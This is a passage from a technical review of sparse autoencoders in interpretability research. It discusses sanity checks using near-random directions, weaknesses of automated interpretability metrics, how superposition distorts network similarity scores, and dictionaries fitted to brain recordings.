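Both methods also penalise each input separately, as if its features were independent of those of neighbouring inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fragment concepts in vision models, which divide an image into patches. Shuffling the patches doesn't change a standard sparse autoencoder's loss, so training doesn't encourage it to represent a lawn with the same unit from one patch to the next. Often several units cover the lawn, each inactive on some patches within the area it covers.

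Their alternative gives each patch one part that should agree with neighbouring patches and another for local detail. It recovered known concepts better than standard autoencoders in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, though the synthetic data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. On activations from a real vision model, its units matched concepts better but its reconstructions were worse, mostly in fine detail. More accurate reconstruction therefore does not always indicate better features.

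Olshausen and Field could compare their filters with cells that physiologists had already recorded. Nobody has a similar list of a language model's features, so researchers often judge a dictionary by how easily people or other models can describe its units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on this test, because sparse autoencoders get similar scores whether the language model has been trained or has random weights. Even a random network's activations reflect regularities in the text, so a dictionary can pick up those regularities and look meaningful without revealing anything the network learned. This was not a problem for images, where the method was supposed to find regularities in the data.

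### Autoencoders held near random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested what sparse autoencoders learn. They first generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

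This test is hard because the compressed sensing formula gives a limit of about 101 dimensions for it. But when all features were equally common, the fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of units active for every input, recovered 99.9% of them, so the information was not simply missing. Another type recovered three of 3,200 features but still accounted for about two thirds of the variance.

They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on a layer of the language model Gemma 2, and restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In another, the directions were random and fixed. In a third, the input weights were random and fixed, so training could change the directions but hardly affect what activated each unit. The table shows results with an average of 160 active units.

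| Autoencoder | Variance accounted for | Detecting a concept with one unit (chance is 0.5) | Editing one fact without changing others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Input weights fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, for example, the goal is to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there. In a fourth test, a language model described units and predicted their activity. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose directions were kept near random scored 0.88.

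These results are striking, but directions described as "near random" can still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the restricted directions have almost no chance of closely matching an arbitrary feature, but a partial match may be enough to pass the tests. When they required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which limits such a match to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68, compared with about 0.55 for fixed directions.

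Restricting the directions also left the input weights free. Those weights determine when a unit is active, which is what the description test measures, so a unit could learn to respond to future dates, for example, while its direction stayed mostly random. When the input weights were fixed instead, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 on that test.

No single restricted version matched full training on everything. Across two models and several layers and designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing, with three training runs for each. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders. It shows that good scores are weak evidence that fully trained autoencoders find the right directions, but it doesn't show that they find the wrong ones.

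Shi and colleagues respond to such problems by grading claims about features. Showing that a layer contains some information supports only a weak claim, while a claim about how the network computes requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. This standard is sensible, but the autoencoder with nearly random directions passed the editing test, which already involves an intervention. One reason may be that the test learns which units to change and can change many at once, so a group of imprecise directions can together produce the intended edit. A stricter test would change one unit and check that the effects match its label, including on inputs where the label predicts no effect.

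Practical results also give reason for caution. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which simpler methods did better on useful tasks, and a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Shi and colleagues still find the recovered features useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, though a direction can be useful for these purposes without being one of the network's own variables.

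### Comparing networks after separating their features

Two networks that mix the same features differently across their neurons can look less alike than they are, as in the rotated code for age and smiling. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose each neuron in one network responds to one feature, while a neuron in the other responds equally to three. If the features are uncorrelated, the second neuron's correlation with its best match in the first network is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

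*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* derives how superposition affects measures that compare whole populations of neurons. If two networks represent the same n features in m neurons each, with independent random directions, their similarity score is about m/(m + n). For 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is about 0.09, even though the networks represent the same features. By the same reasoning, two networks with 500 neurons each that shared only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17, higher than the first pair despite having less in common.

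Separating the features first should remove this distortion. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then scored how well the units of one network matched those of the other. Using sparse autoencoder units instead of neurons raised the score in the deepest layer of both network designs, but lowered it in an intermediate layer of one of them, ResNet50. They suggest that features in that layer may already be fairly separate, so the autoencoder's errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further.

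They also used the networks' activations to predict brain scans from four people, each of whom had seen 10,000 images three times. For one representative person, predictions from autoencoder units were 13.9% better than predictions from neurons for ResNet50 and 3.5% better for a vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns.

The improvement could also come from the extra units and nonlinear step that an autoencoder adds, both of which can help a linear prediction even if the units don't correspond to the network's features. Longon and colleagues used untrained autoencoders as a control when comparing networks, and they acknowledge that a trained one might construct new features instead of separating existing ones. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders would be a stricter control, because they learn a good deal while their directions stay close to random.

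*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* reports a similar gain for most pairs of vision models and layers. But its autoencoders learned partly by reconstructing one model's activations from the other's, which gave them an advantage over the raw activations.

Neither result shows that the brain uses feature superposition. Longon and colleagues applied the autoencoder only to the artificial network, so a better prediction could mean that only the network's features were mixed. They say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition. The distortion would also be smaller if different networks mixed their features in the same way, which is possible given Khosla and colleagues' evidence that networks and brains share some axes.

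### Dictionaries fitted to brain recordings

Researchers have also begun to fit dictionaries to brain activity, but with far less data. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, while *BrainExplore* (2025) used about 10,000 measured brain scans and about 120,000 that another model had predicted from images. Because over 90% of the samples were predictions, the dictionary may partly describe the model that made them. The predictions for noisy parts of the brain were also often close to zero, so a single autoencoder trained on both kinds of scan gave sparser codes for the predicted ones. As with other brain scans, even a clear direction in such data is weak evidence about how single cells share features.

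*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) trains a transformer to predict behaviour from neural recordings, then fits a sparse autoencoder to the transformer's internal activations. The resulting units may therefore describe how the transformer organises the data rather than how the brain does.

A simpler method than a sparse autoencoder may sometimes find more interpretable directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared a sparse autoencoder with K-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. On an image network's activations, the K-means directions were the most interpretable, followed by the autoencoder's directions and then single neurons. K-means assigns each input to exactly one cluster, so it is the extreme case of a sparse code, with one active unit at a time. The paper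 also reports that in recordings of neural responses to images, combinations of neurons were easier to interpret on average than single neurons. The K-means result is a reason not to treat such interpretability as proof that a population represents each input as a sum of several sparse features.
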